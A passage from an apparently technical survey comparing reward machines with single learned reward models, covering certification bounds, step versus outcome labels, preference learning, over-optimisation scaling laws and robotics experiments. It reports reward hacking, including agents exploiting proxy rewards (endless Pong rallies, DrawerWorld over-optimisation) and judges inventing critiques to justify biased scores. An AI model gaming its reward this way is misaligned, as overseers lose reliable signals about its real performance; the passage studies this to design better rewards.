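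The argument starts with how much data it takes just to certify a system. Suppose testers want to know whether a system fails at a rate of at most ε, and its true rate is 2ε. On average, they will need 1/(2ε) examples to see one failure. With far fewer, they will probably see none and be unable to tell the bad system from a good one. Certifying a failure rate of ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε examples. For one failure in a million, that means about a million examples, and training such a system is likely to take far more.

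Now suppose that a failure g occurs only if T separate checks all fail. A car might overlook another vehicle, for instance, only if both its camera system and its radar system miss it. Let zₜ be the event that check t fails. The checks are *c-approximately independent* if earlier failures raise the probability of the next one by a factor of at most c:

P(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁) ≤ c · P(zₜ).

Multiplying these inequalities together gives

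P(g) ≤ cᵀ · P(z₁) · P(z₂) · … · P(z_T).

For three checks that each fail 1% of the time, with c = 1.1, the bound is (1.1 × 0.01)³ = 1.331 × 10⁻⁶, or about 1.3 in a million.

This approach needs far less data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use a standard result: if a check fails on none of m random examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its failure rate is at most 4 log(1/δ)/m. About 1,640 examples without a failure are enough to bound the failure rate of each of the three checks at 1%, with 95% confidence that all three bounds hold. Certifying a failure rate of 1.3 in a million directly would take about nine million examples by the same formula.

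However, the bound depends heavily on c. If the errors are fully dependent, all three checks fail on the same 1% of examples, so the system also fails on 1%. In that case c is 100 and the bound is (100 × 0.01)³ = 1, which is uninformative because no failure rate can exceed 1. (The first check has no earlier check to depend on, so cᵀ⁻¹ could replace cᵀ, which would give exactly 1%.) The true failure rate of 1% is about 7,500 times the bound for nearly independent checks, but testing each check separately would give the same results in both cases.

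Showing by random testing that c is small takes at least as many examples as testing the whole system directly. To learn how often the third check fails when the first two have failed, testers need examples in which the first two fail together, and only about one example in 9,000 qualifies. By the same formula, they would need roughly 1,100 such cases, or about ten million examples in all. Engineers can instead produce difficult cases deliberately, or argue from knowledge of the world, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua do when they reason that cars in a dangerous position are close and therefore easier to detect. A similar argument is harder to make for three detectors built on one language model, because they may well share mistakes.

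Both designs can have redundancy, since a developer could also train several reward models and require them to agree. The advantage of modular designs is that their checks can use different kinds of evidence, such as a payment log and the text of a message, which makes a small c more believable.

### When errors add, and when every part works

Error rates multiply only when checks are redundant. Suppose the office installs three detectors for *misleading* and treats a message as misleading if any of them flags it. A misleading message goes unflagged only if all three miss it, so the miss rates multiply. But a single mistaken detector is enough to cause a false alarm, so three false-alarm rates of 1% give a total of up to 3%. Errors also add when detectors do different jobs. If *approved*, *paid* and *closed* must all be right for an episode to earn the right reward, error rates of 1% each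 can give up to 3% of episodes the wrong reward.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua cover this case in their Lemma 2. If all k modules work at least half the time, then

P(system fails) ≤ 2 · [P(g₁) + … + P(g_k)] + P(system fails | every module works),

where gⱼ now means that module j fails. (A direct argument gives the same bound without the 2.) The last term is a residual that covers failures with no faulty module behind them. Their example is a sudden tyre explosion, and they assume that such events are rare enough to ignore.

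For a reward, this residual includes the errors caused by an incomplete vocabulary. In the earlier example of 1,000 office episodes, 70 had clean logs although the agent had misled the user. If the vocabulary contained only *approved*, *paid* and *closed*, the reward would be wrong in those 70 episodes even if every detector were perfect. The residual would be 7%, and testing the detectors would not reveal it. People would have to judge whole episodes, and certifying that the residual is below ε would again take on the order of 1/ε episodes. Separate tests can thus greatly reduce the effort of controlling errors inside the parts, but not the effort of finding omissions.

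### Labelling the steps or only the outcome

Small detectors can also be trained on labels for every step, which show where an episode went wrong in a way that a single verdict on all 100 steps does not. Learning theorists have worked out how much such labels can help in a simplified setting.

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) considers an unknown rule that reads a string of symbols and produces the next one. The rule runs T times, each time adding its output to the string, and the last symbol is the answer. The learner has to predict the answer for new inputs. Each training example shows an input with either its answer alone (outcome labels) or all T symbols (step labels).

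The number of examples the learner needs depends on d, the VC dimension of the set of candidate rules. VC dimension measures the set's flexibility as the largest number of inputs on which its rules can produce every possible pattern of zeros and ones. With outcome labels, a number of examples proportional to d × T is always enough for a fixed target accuracy. This bound cannot be improved much in general, because for any d and T, Joshi and colleagues construct a set on which every learner with fewer than dT/2 examples can have an error of at least 25%. For d = 10 and T = 100, that threshold is 500 examples.

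With step labels, they show that the number needs to grow only with log T. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, removed even the logarithm. For any set of rules with finite VC dimension, the number of step-labelled examples that suffices for an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ is

(C/ε) · (log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)),

where C depends on the set of rules but not on T. A rough explanation is that two effects cancel. In a longer sequence there are more chances for one mistake to spoil the answer, so each step has to be more accurate, but each sequence also supplies more labelled steps to learn from.

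Linear growth with outcome labels is a worst case. Hanneke and colleagues prove that almost any rate between constant and linear can occur, depending on the set of rules. For a finite set of rules, Joshi and colleagues give a bound that does not depend on T with either kind of label. They suggest that the greatest advantage of step labels may be computational. For rules that compare a weighted sum of recent symbols with a threshold, linear programming can efficiently find a suitable rule from step labels, but no efficient method exists with outcome labels alone if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

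These results count sequences, but the cost of labelling depends on the number of labels. Each sequence with step labels has T of them, so even if the number of sequences stays constant, the number of labels grows in proportion to T, as it does in the worst case with outcome labels. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) reduce this growth for semiautomata, which are essentially reward machines without the rewards. A semiautomaton has a state and a fixed rule for updating it after each input. Their learner chooses which intermediate states to ask about, builds models for short stretches and joins them. The number of labels then grows more slowly than any power of T, but the annotator has to answer the learner's chosen questions instead of labelling a fixed dataset.

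A whole task is sometimes easier to learn than its steps. Hanneke and colleagues construct a set of rules for which the answer can be predicted without any training data when T is even, but no learner can succeed when T is odd, even with step labels. A process that writes an arbitrary symbol at one step and erases it at the next would behave this way. The result is always blank after an even number of steps, but nobody could learn to predict the symbols in between. The set has infinite VC dimension, so it does not contradict the theorem, but it shows that the theorem relies on the steps themselves being learnable. The same can happen in practice when people readily agree that a finished repair works but disagree about whether each action along the way was good.

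Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, make a broader case against paying for step labels. In their setting the total reward is a sum of rewards for H individual steps, and the learner sees only the total. They fit a model of the step rewards whose sums match the observed totals. If n is the number of trajectories, the error in a policy's estimated value is then at most of the order of

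H^(3/2) · √(C · log(N/δ)/n),

where N is the number of candidate reward models and C measures how well the data cover the states and actions that the policy visits. Under good coverage, outcome labels are therefore no harder to learn from than step labels, up to a polynomial factor in H. This is compatible with the linear growth that Joshi and colleagues found, since a linear factor is polynomial too.

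This result requires each step's reward to depend only on the current state and action. A history-dependent reward meets that requirement if the state includes the reward machine's state. A learner that does not know the machine could instead use the entire history as the state, but then each history is a separate state, and covering all the states means covering nearly all the trajectories, which can take exponentially more data. The result therefore also gives some support to an explicit machine, as long as its states record the parts of the history that affect the reward.

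In practice, step labels have sometimes helped considerably. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) trained reward models on solutions to mathematics problems, using a larger reward model to supply the labels. Models trained on step labels chose better solutions than those trained on outcome labels at every amount of data tested. The advantage was largest when the outcome labels came from checking only the final answer, partly because wrong reasoning sometimes reaches a right answer. Jia and colleagues suspect that such gaps arise from the learning algorithms, not because outcome labels contain too little information.

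### Which assumptions a reward machine meets

One can apply the theory to a reward machine by treating the agent's trajectory as the input and the sequence of machine states as the intermediate symbols. This setup only partly fits the assumptions of Joshi and colleagues and of Hanneke and colleagues.

| Assumption | Does a reward machine with learned detectors meet it? |
|---|---|
| The same rule applies at every step | Yes, if the detectors and transitions stay fixed during an episode |
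| There are finitely many symbols | Yes, since the vocabulary and the set of machine states are finite |
| The training data include correct labels for the steps | Yes for Li and colleagues, who assume true labels for every moment; no if the data contain only rewards |
| At least one candidate rule makes no mistakes | Plausible for *paid*, doubtful for *misleading* |
| New cases resemble the training data | No, once a policy starts to train against the reward |

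In one respect the reward designer's problem is easier than the theory assumes, because the designer writes the transitions and only the detectors have to be learned. If each detector can label a moment without the history, training it is ordinary classification, and every labelled moment is a training example.

How much the step labels add depends on the rule. For a robot that must complete ten subgoals in order, they record separately ten results that a single verdict would combine. For the honesty rule, they add only the time at which the agent misled someone. If the agent sends the user only one message per case, the label for that step and the verdict on honesty contain the same information, and the theory gives no reason to expect any saving.

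## The case for one learned reward model

When a single judgement can decide whether a requirement is met, as with the honesty rule, a temporal formula around the detector adds little. Supporters of a single reward model think many requirements are like this, and that learning the whole judgement at once has other advantages. The approach is also established practice. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on people's preferences as the most common kind of learned reward for language models.

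### Recognising what nobody can list

People can often tell which of two behaviours is better without being able to list their criteria. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted a simulated robot to do backflips but saw no clear way to write the reward by hand. Instead, they watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat, though nobody had defined "upside down" or "landed". They asked for comparisons rather than scores because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons.

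A single learned reward model doesn't need a vocabulary of predicates fixed in advance. If a reviewer prefers one report because the other gives the amount in a currency the user doesn't use, the comparison captures the currency problem even though no designer thought of a predicate for it. But the model will learn to penalize the problem only if enough comparisons depend on it.

A single model can also weigh considerations differently depending on context. Leaving out the amount matters little if the user set it an hour ago, but a great deal if it has doubled since. Because the model is trained on the whole verdict, it can learn that two omissions, each harmless alone, are misleading together. A rule that combines two separate detectors would receive two labels of "not misleading" and could not distinguish this case from a harmless one.

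A single reward model can in principle handle order in time, because, as Christiano and colleagues point out, it could read the entire sequence of observations. But it would have to learn from examples that payment must follow approval, a requirement that is one exact line in the office's payment rule.

### From comparisons to a score

Most reward models learn from comparisons through the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each behaviour has a score r, and that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends on the gap between the scores:

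P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Chess ratings work in much the same way. In Christiano and colleagues' version, r(A) is the sum of the predicted rewards for the steps in clip A. Training minimizes the loss, −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice.

Suppose a reviewer prefers report A, which states the amount at the top, to report B, which buries it. The table shows the loss for four possible pairs of scores. The last column, 1 − P, shows how strongly training pushes the two scores apart.

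| r(A) | r(B) | P(A preferred) | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3.2 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Pairs that the model already ranks correctly and confidently therefore have almost no further effect on training, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes as an implicit focus on hard examples. People make careless choices, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of the answers were random.

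Only the gap between scores matters, since adding 10 to every score would change nothing in the table. Unlike the office machine's −1, a score of 1.2 is therefore not enough by itself to judge whether a report is acceptable.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. Atari games were harder. In Q*bert, the agent never learned to beat the first level from human feedback, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. Longer clips give people more context but take longer to judge and yield less information per frame.

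### Models that write before they score

A *scalar* reward model is usually a pretrained language model whose last layer, which predicted the next word, has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. It needs only one pass over the prompt and response. A *generative* reward model outputs its evaluation as text, and may write out its reasoning first. For example, the DeepSeek-GRM model in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) writes principles and critiques before it scores each response from 1 to 10.

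Whether a reward model that writes its own criteria is still monolithic depends on what determines the score. If software counts how many criteria the response meets, the design is a rubric, whoever wrote the criteria. If the model writes some criteria and then chooses a number, the number need not follow from them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn in *RubricBench* that generative models often invent critiques to justify a biased judgement. One could test for this by reversing a single finding in the model's text and letting the model finish. If the score stays the same, the finding didn't affect it. The criteria also change from one prompt to the next, so developers can't measure one criterion's error rate over hundreds of replies, as they can with a fixed proposition.

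The criteria that models write for themselves are also not very good yet. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,147 pairs of responses, many chosen because the worse one looked better on the surface, and had experts write yes-or-no criteria for each task. Model judges were about 27 percentage points more accurate with the experts' criteria than with their own. The models tended to miss unstated requirements, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. The study also weakens the argument that people cannot list what they want, since the experts did so, usually in four to six checks and without seeing any responses. But they had to write a new list for every task, and each list needed two annotators and a senior reviewer.

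### Over-optimisation

A reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what people compared. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. Collecting new comparisons throughout training prevented this kind of exploit.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the problem systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the results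 with the gold model.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of responses has moved from the original one. The gold score, relative to its starting value, followed these curves:

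- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α describes the initial gain and β the later decline. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the divergence formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, converts that peak into a number of samples. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, or n ≈ 150. At d = 3, or n ≈ 22,000, the gold score has fallen to 0.75. The proxy's own score keeps rising, so developers who watch only the proxy would not notice the decline.

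Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it also correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies did better, and in reinforcement learning this was entirely because β was smaller. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size performed barely better than chance. Penalising divergence from the original model acted like stopping early and did not improve the best gold score for a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

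These experiments used GPT-3-generation models. The gold model was an imperfect stand-in for people, and the curves don't measure any gap between its scores and what people want. Gao and colleagues also believed their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and advised caution in extrapolating the results to models that can.

### What newer models change

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and asked how much more data helps. In their theoretical model, the gain in true quality is at most

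σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of quality among responses, K the allowed divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the bound, and only more data can. Even that helps slowly. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain grew roughly in line with √(log M). If it were exactly proportional, 500 times as much data would raise the gain by only about 40%. Reaching that best gain also means knowing when to stop, and Aouad and colleagues found the stopping point with gold scores, which developers don't have in practice.

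There is better evidence that reward models improve as their base models do. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The gold model had 32 billion parameters and was trained on Reddit votes. When the model writing the stories had 4 billion parameters, the 14-billion judge was the best of those that gave only a verdict. Among judges that reasoned first, the 8-billion one was slightly better than the 14-billion one.

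The same experiments show that a more accurate judge can be a worse reward. At every size, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed test set. Yet judges that answered directly trained better writers in seven of eight matched settings, as scored by the gold model. One reasoning judge also trained a better writer at an earlier stage, when its accuracy was 79.2%, than at a later one, when it was 82.3%. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The gold model was also a direct-answer judge, so its scores may have been biased towards writers trained by judges of the same kind. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, the direct-answer side won only 42. Writers with high gold scores could also have obvious faults. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best direct-answer run had the same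 opening line.

### Harmless rewording and ensembles

Current reward models can also fail without any optimisation against them. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of edit, such as paraphrases, typos and extra quotation marks, to a standard test set. These edits should not change which of two responses is better, but all ten leading models tested lost accuracy, and some edits pushed models below chance. In the test set's mathematics problems, every correct solution put its answer in a box and every wrong one put it under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Large models and generative models were about as fragile as small and scalar ones.

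Training can reduce this fragility. Wu and colleagues added a penalty whenever a model scored a response and its paraphrase differently. Across all the edits, the average drop in accuracy on ordinary chat shrank from 15.3 to 7.9 points, although the penalty used only paraphrases. Accuracy on unedited chat examples fell from 93.6% to 90.5%, but a separate language model preferred the responses selected by the more robust reward model in up to 59% of comparisons. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has since used the same edits to compare other methods for training robust models.

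Another approach is to penalise responses for which the reward estimate is untrustworthy, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents as a natural response to optimising a misspecified model. Disagreement among several reward models might reveal such responses, and averaging them might cancel their errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show when this works. If J judges have errors of variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the error of their mean has variance

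σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

For four judges with ρ = 0.5, the variance of the average error is 0.625σ², the same as 1.6 independent judges would give. In their tests, four real judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The true figure may be higher, because they measured the errors against another learned judge, whose own noise looks like an error that all four share.

Disagreement between judges reveals only the errors they do not share. If every judge overrates confident prose by the same amount, their scores alone cannot show whether confident prose is better or the judges are biased. Averaging the scores of five judges gave a modest gain in practice. When judges selected from 32 answers to school mathematics problems, this method chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did.

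### Probing a score that nobody can read

Proponents of structured rewards object that a single score doesn't show the reasons behind it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls such a score a lossy compression of what people want, in which a valid proof and a fabricated argument may receive the same score. A reviewer who sees only the score can't tell which of the two received it, or whether the tone counted for more than the content.

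Supporters of single models can reply that developers can learn what affects a model's scores without inspecting its weights, by changing one feature of a response, keeping the rest fixed and comparing the scores. The experiment with mathematics formats revealed a reliance on formatting this way. The office could move the amount from the last line of a report to the first, or swap the approval and the payment in the record, and see whether the score changes as it should.

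This is a good reply, but probing finds only what testers think to vary. Testers must still choose a vocabulary of features, though a missing feature at this stage means a missed test and not necessarily a faulty reward. Probes also cover only the examples that testers edit, and training may lead the policy to quite different behaviour. An explicit machine is clearly better for the payment rule because, given correct labels, it penalises every payment made before approval, while probes can show only that a single model penalised the early payments in the test. The machine has no such advantage for the honesty rule, because developers would need the same probes for the *misleading* detector.

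## Reward-machine experiments with learned labels

So far the evidence for each design has come mostly from theory and from experiments on that design alone. Two studies train policies with both designs. *RM-VLM*, by Parac, Ardon and colleagues, compares using a vision-language model to label single predicates for a reward machine with using the same model to judge the whole task. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, by Li and colleagues, tests whether a vocabulary learned from one set of recordings carries over to tasks that the recordings rarely or never show.

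### One vision-language model used in two ways

Parac, Ardon and colleagues set 12 tasks in three simulated worlds. GeoGrid is an 8-by-8 grid, seen from above, with a circle and a triangle in each of three colours. OGBench-Scene has a robot arm, a cube, and a drawer and a window that lock. In MiniWorld-Pickup, an agent moves around a 3D room collecting coloured balls and boxes. It sees only what is in front of it, and objects disappear when it picks them up.

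The policies learned from recorded episodes that contained no rewards, so each method had to supply its own. The study compares four methods:

- Imitation copies the recorded actions and uses no reward.
- A progress judge, called Generative Value Learning, shows the model an episode's frames in random order and asks how far along the task each one is.
- A success judge asks the model whether the task is complete and gives a reward only if it is.
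- The reward machine gets its labels from the model by asking about one predicate at a time, such as whether the drawer is open.

Both judges received the full instruction in words. The model was always Gemma-4-31B, which has open weights. The table shows success rates for seven of the tasks, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Imitation | Progress judge | Success judge | Reward machine |
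|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid Sequence: visit the red, green and blue triangles in that order | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| GeoGrid Logic: visit all six objects, red before blue before green | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Robot Open: open the drawer and the window | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Robot Close+Lock: close both and lock them | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| Robot Cube-in-Drawer: put the cube in the drawer | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
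| MiniWorld Safety: collect three balls in order, never a box | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| MiniWorld Alternation: collect a ball, a box, then a ball | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.93 |

The reward machine had the highest success rate on all 12 tasks. On most of them, policies trained with the judges' rewards did about as well as imitation, so those rewards helped very little. When the researchers repeated the robot tasks with a different learning algorithm, the reward machine again had the highest success rate on all four. However, with the same kind of reward, changing the algorithm raised success on Close+Lock from 0.53 to 0.92 and lowered it on Cube-in-Drawer from 0.87 to 0.61.

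These differences are large, but the methods differed in more than what the model was asked. The policies trained with a machine also received a running estimate of the machine's state as an input. The baselines in GeoGrid and MiniWorld instead had a recurrent network, which had to learn what to remember. No experiment gave the machine's state to a policy trained on a judge's reward, so the differences in success rate could come from a better reward, a better memory in the policy, or both. The machine method also relied on experts to write the predicates and machines, and on some correctly labelled recordings to estimate how often each detector errs.

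The judges were also a weak version of the single reward model, because they had no training on comparisons or ratings for these tasks. The study therefore shows that asking a general-purpose model for an overall verdict works badly here, but not that using a trained reward model would.

Most of the gap on Cube-in-Drawer probably comes from how each method posed its question and used the answer, rather than from structure. The instruction is almost identical to one predicate, "the cube is inside the drawer", which the model labelled with 99.3% accuracy. The expert's machine adds earlier stages, such as unlocking the drawer, but a simpler variant without such stages still succeeded 84% of the time. The success judge had to answer nearly the same question as the predicate, but it led to a policy that succeeded 2% of the time. One difference is that every predicate question came with two reference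 images, one where the predicate holds and one where it doesn't.

The GeoGrid results are better evidence for structure, because there the order of events decides success and a single image doesn't reveal it.

### Splitting the question or remembering the past

A reward machine helps the question-answering model by splitting a complicated question into simple ones and by recording which sub-goals the agent has finished. Parac, Ardon and colleagues tested these two functions separately in GeoGrid. In episodes where the agent follows an optimal path, they measured how well the frames' estimated progress correlated with their true order in time. A correlation of 1 means that estimated progress rises at every step.

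The test of splitting a task into separate questions used the task "reach a red object or a triangle" and 200 optimal episodes. One question about the whole task gave a correlation of 0.931. Asking about red objects and triangles separately, then taking the higher answer for each frame, gave 0.944. Both figures have a standard error of 0.010, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

To test memory, they used "reach a triangle, then a circle". The results were very different.

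| Condition | Correlation with true order |
|---|---|
| One question about the whole task | 0.541 |
| The same question, with visited objects painted yellow | 0.878 |
| Episode divided where the agent reaches the triangle, each part judged separately | 0.986 |

In a grid, an agent standing beside the circle may be one step from success or may not have visited the triangle yet, and the image is the same in both cases. Yellow paint shows in the image whether the agent has visited the triangle, while dividing the episode supplies that information through a predicate label.

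Part of the improvement from 0.541 to 0.986 comes from dividing the episode. Suppose one cuts an episode into two equal halves, gives every frame in the later half a higher value than every frame in the earlier half, and shuffles the values within each half. The rank correlation is already 0.75. A detector that finds the cut correctly could therefore beat the undivided estimate without being able to judge progress between sub-goals.

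The test also explains the progress judge's weakness better than it explains the machine's success, because the machine results in the first table used no progress estimates of this kind. Adding them did not substantially change final performance. The test suggests that the judge did poorly because it had no record of the past, and that simpler questions alone would not have helped much.

The progress judge lacks memory partly by design, since it shuffles the frames, but a single reward model can learn to keep its own record without an explicit machine. The reward model in *RoboLongR* (2026), for example, has a recurrent module that carries information through a robot's episode and takes no subtask labels as input. A reward machine adds a record whose contents the designer has chosen and can read.

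### Who wrote the machines

Parac, Ardon and colleagues also had Gemma write the predicates and machines from the task descriptions, ten times for each of the 12 tasks. In 114 of the 120 runs, the machine matched the expert's, meaning that both accepted the same shortest label sequences, up to 15 steps long. The other six machines were malformed, and some allowed two different moves from the same state on the same label. When given the expert's predicates, Gemma wrote an equivalent machine every time.

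Splitting the problem helped more here than in the progress test. The successful prompt asked for a separate small machine for each independent sub-goal, and software then combined the machines. When the prompt asked for one machine for the whole task, only 87 of 120 runs succeeded, even with the expert's predicates. All ten attempts failed on each of three robot tasks whose sub-goals the robot can finish in more than one order.

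However, the policies in the main comparison used expert-written machines, so 114 out of 120 does not measure how often the full process turns a sentence into a successful trained policy. The prompts also contained detailed advice for each world, and writing that advice is part of the specification work. The MiniWorld prompts included instructions on when to add transitions that reject an object collected out of order.

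Li and colleagues asked two older OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4o, to write each of the four GeoGrid machines five times. o3 was right every time. GPT-4o was right on three tasks, but all five of its machines for Logic had one wrong transition, which changed the reward. An expert can find such an error by reading the machine, but only by carefully checking a solution with 10 states and 18 transitions.

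### A vocabulary learned once and used for new tasks

Li and colleagues also used GeoGrid, with the five predicates for colours and shapes. Their other world, DrawerWorld, has a robot arm, two drawers and three boxes. Its 11 predicates record which drawers are open, which boxes the robot is lifting and which box is in which drawer.

The researchers collected recordings before training on any task. In GeoGrid, these were 5,000 episodes of random movement. In DrawerWorld, they operated the robot by hand for 350 episodes, opening drawers and moving boxes, and never deliberately handled more than one box in an episode. A hand-written program labelled these recordings. The agent learned detectors from the labelled recordings and relied on those detectors from then on.

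Correct rewards alone may not be enough to learn from. A robot that moves at random will almost never lift a box, so it will almost never be rewarded for lifting one. Li and colleagues therefore also learned, for each predicate and its negation, a value function that estimates how close the agent is to making it true. If the agent can make a predicate true in k steps, the value is γᵏ, where γ is a discount slightly below 1. Five predicates need 10 functions and 11 need 22, regardless of the number of tasks.

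To estimate progress towards a combination, they took a minimum for "and" and a maximum for "or":

V(φ and ψ) ≈ min(V(φ), V(ψ))

V(φ or ψ) ≈ max(V(φ), V(ψ))

Suppose γ = 0.97, the nearest red object is a circle two steps away, the nearest triangle is a blue one three steps away, and the red triangle is ten steps away. The value for "red" is 0.97² ≈ 0.94 and the value for "triangle" is 0.97³ ≈ 0.91. The minimum gives "red and triangle" a value of 0.91, but the true value is 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74. The agent appears to be near a red triangle when it is only near something red and near some triangle. Li and colleagues show that the minimum can never be too low and the maximum can never be too high. The minimum can even give a high value to an impossible combination.

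The machine then connects these estimates across time. For the current state s and machine state u, the estimated value is the largest value, over all transitions out of u, of

V(φ) · (r + γ · v(u′)),

where φ is the condition for the transition, r its reward and v(u′) a rough value for the next machine state, computed from the machine alone. The agent receives extra reward when this estimate rises and loses reward when it falls.

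The main competitor was a task-specific reward model, a single recurrent network for each world that read the history and predicted the reward, the end of the episode and the best achievable value for each task. Li and colleagues trained it on the same recordings, using the true labels to compute the correct reward for every moment. They then used each method to train policies by reinforcement learning. The table shows the average true reward per episode.

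| Task | Best episode in the recordings | Machine with learned labels | Same, without progress estimates | Task-specific reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid Sequence | 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0 |
| GeoGrid Loop: repeat the sequence | 3 | 5.36 | 4.68 | 0 |
| GeoGrid Logic | 1 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0 |
| GeoGrid Safety: three colours in order, no triangles | 1 | 1.00 | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Hold the red box as long as possible | 736 | 1538 | 0 | 0 |
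| Pick up all three boxes in order | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal the green box if a drawer hides it, then lift it | 1 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |

The task with three boxes is the clearest evidence that a vocabulary can carry over to a new task. The trained robot completed it every time, although none of the recordings showed the robot doing so. The recordings did show each box being lifted, so the detectors did not have to recognise anything new, and the reward machine specified the new sequence.

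In the column without progress estimates, the agent had learned labels and a correct machine but earned nothing on all three robot tasks, because it never found a reward. The reusable value functions were therefore as necessary as the reusable detectors.

Labels from a vision-language model can sometimes replace hand-written labels. Parac, Ardon and colleagues trained GeoGrid detectors on Gemma's labels and matched the final performance of Li and colleagues' method on all four tasks. Together, these results support reusing detectors in new combinations within one world. The experiments did not test whether a detector works in a new world, or whether a fixed vocabulary is enough when a new task needs a new distinction.

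### How few successes the single model had seen

In DrawerWorld, policies trained on the task-specific reward model severely over-optimised it, earning high reward from the model but almost no true reward. The reward machine's reward rose together with the true reward on every task.

However, the single model had very few successes to learn from. The average reward in the recordings was 0.04 for GeoGrid Sequence, so about 200 of the 5,000 episodes succeeded. For Logic it rounded to 0.00, which means fewer than 25 successes. The three-box task had no successes, so no learner could have discovered from the rewards that the boxes must come in a particular order. Li and colleagues suggest that rare successes explain why the model predicted almost no reward on most GeoGrid tasks.

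The detectors learned from the same episodes but had far more examples. Two of the 64 cells hold red objects. If a random agent visits cells about equally often, it stands on red in roughly 15,000 of the 500,000 recorded moments, compared with about 200 that earn a reward in Sequence. The machine also supplied the rule for combining colours and shapes, which the single model had to infer from the rewards.

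The comparison therefore combines labels for every step, a known rule and separate learned parts. It shows that this combination is far more efficient when the designer knows the rule. It doesn't show that a single model would fail given a reasonable number of successes, or new feedback during training. Christiano and colleagues found that such feedback prevented their Pong agent from exploiting its reward model.

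A scarcity of successful recordings may not explain every failure. In the green-box task, the average reward was 0.22, or about 77 successes in 350 recordings, but the policy trained on the single model still earned no reward. The reward machine also failed on this task without good progress estimates, so the cause could be the single model's reward, its value estimates or both.

The detectors' task in DrawerWorld was also easy. Their inputs included the positions of the objects and the gripper, and their training labels contained no mistakes. Whether a lifted box is off the table can almost be calculated from those positions. Agreement between the machine's reward and the true reward is therefore much less surprising here than it would be for a predicate like *misleading*.

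### Robot rewards that track stages

Robotics researchers have also compared single progress scores with rewards that track stages. In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to identify the current stage of a task and estimate progress within it. They used this score to give more weight to useful moments when training a policy on recorded demonstrations of T-shirt folding. The policy folded a flattened shirt in 10 of 12 attempts and a crumpled one in 8 of 12. With ReWiND, which estimates progress without explicit stages, the policy succeeded in 6 of 12 and 3 of 12. Either difference alone could be due to chance.

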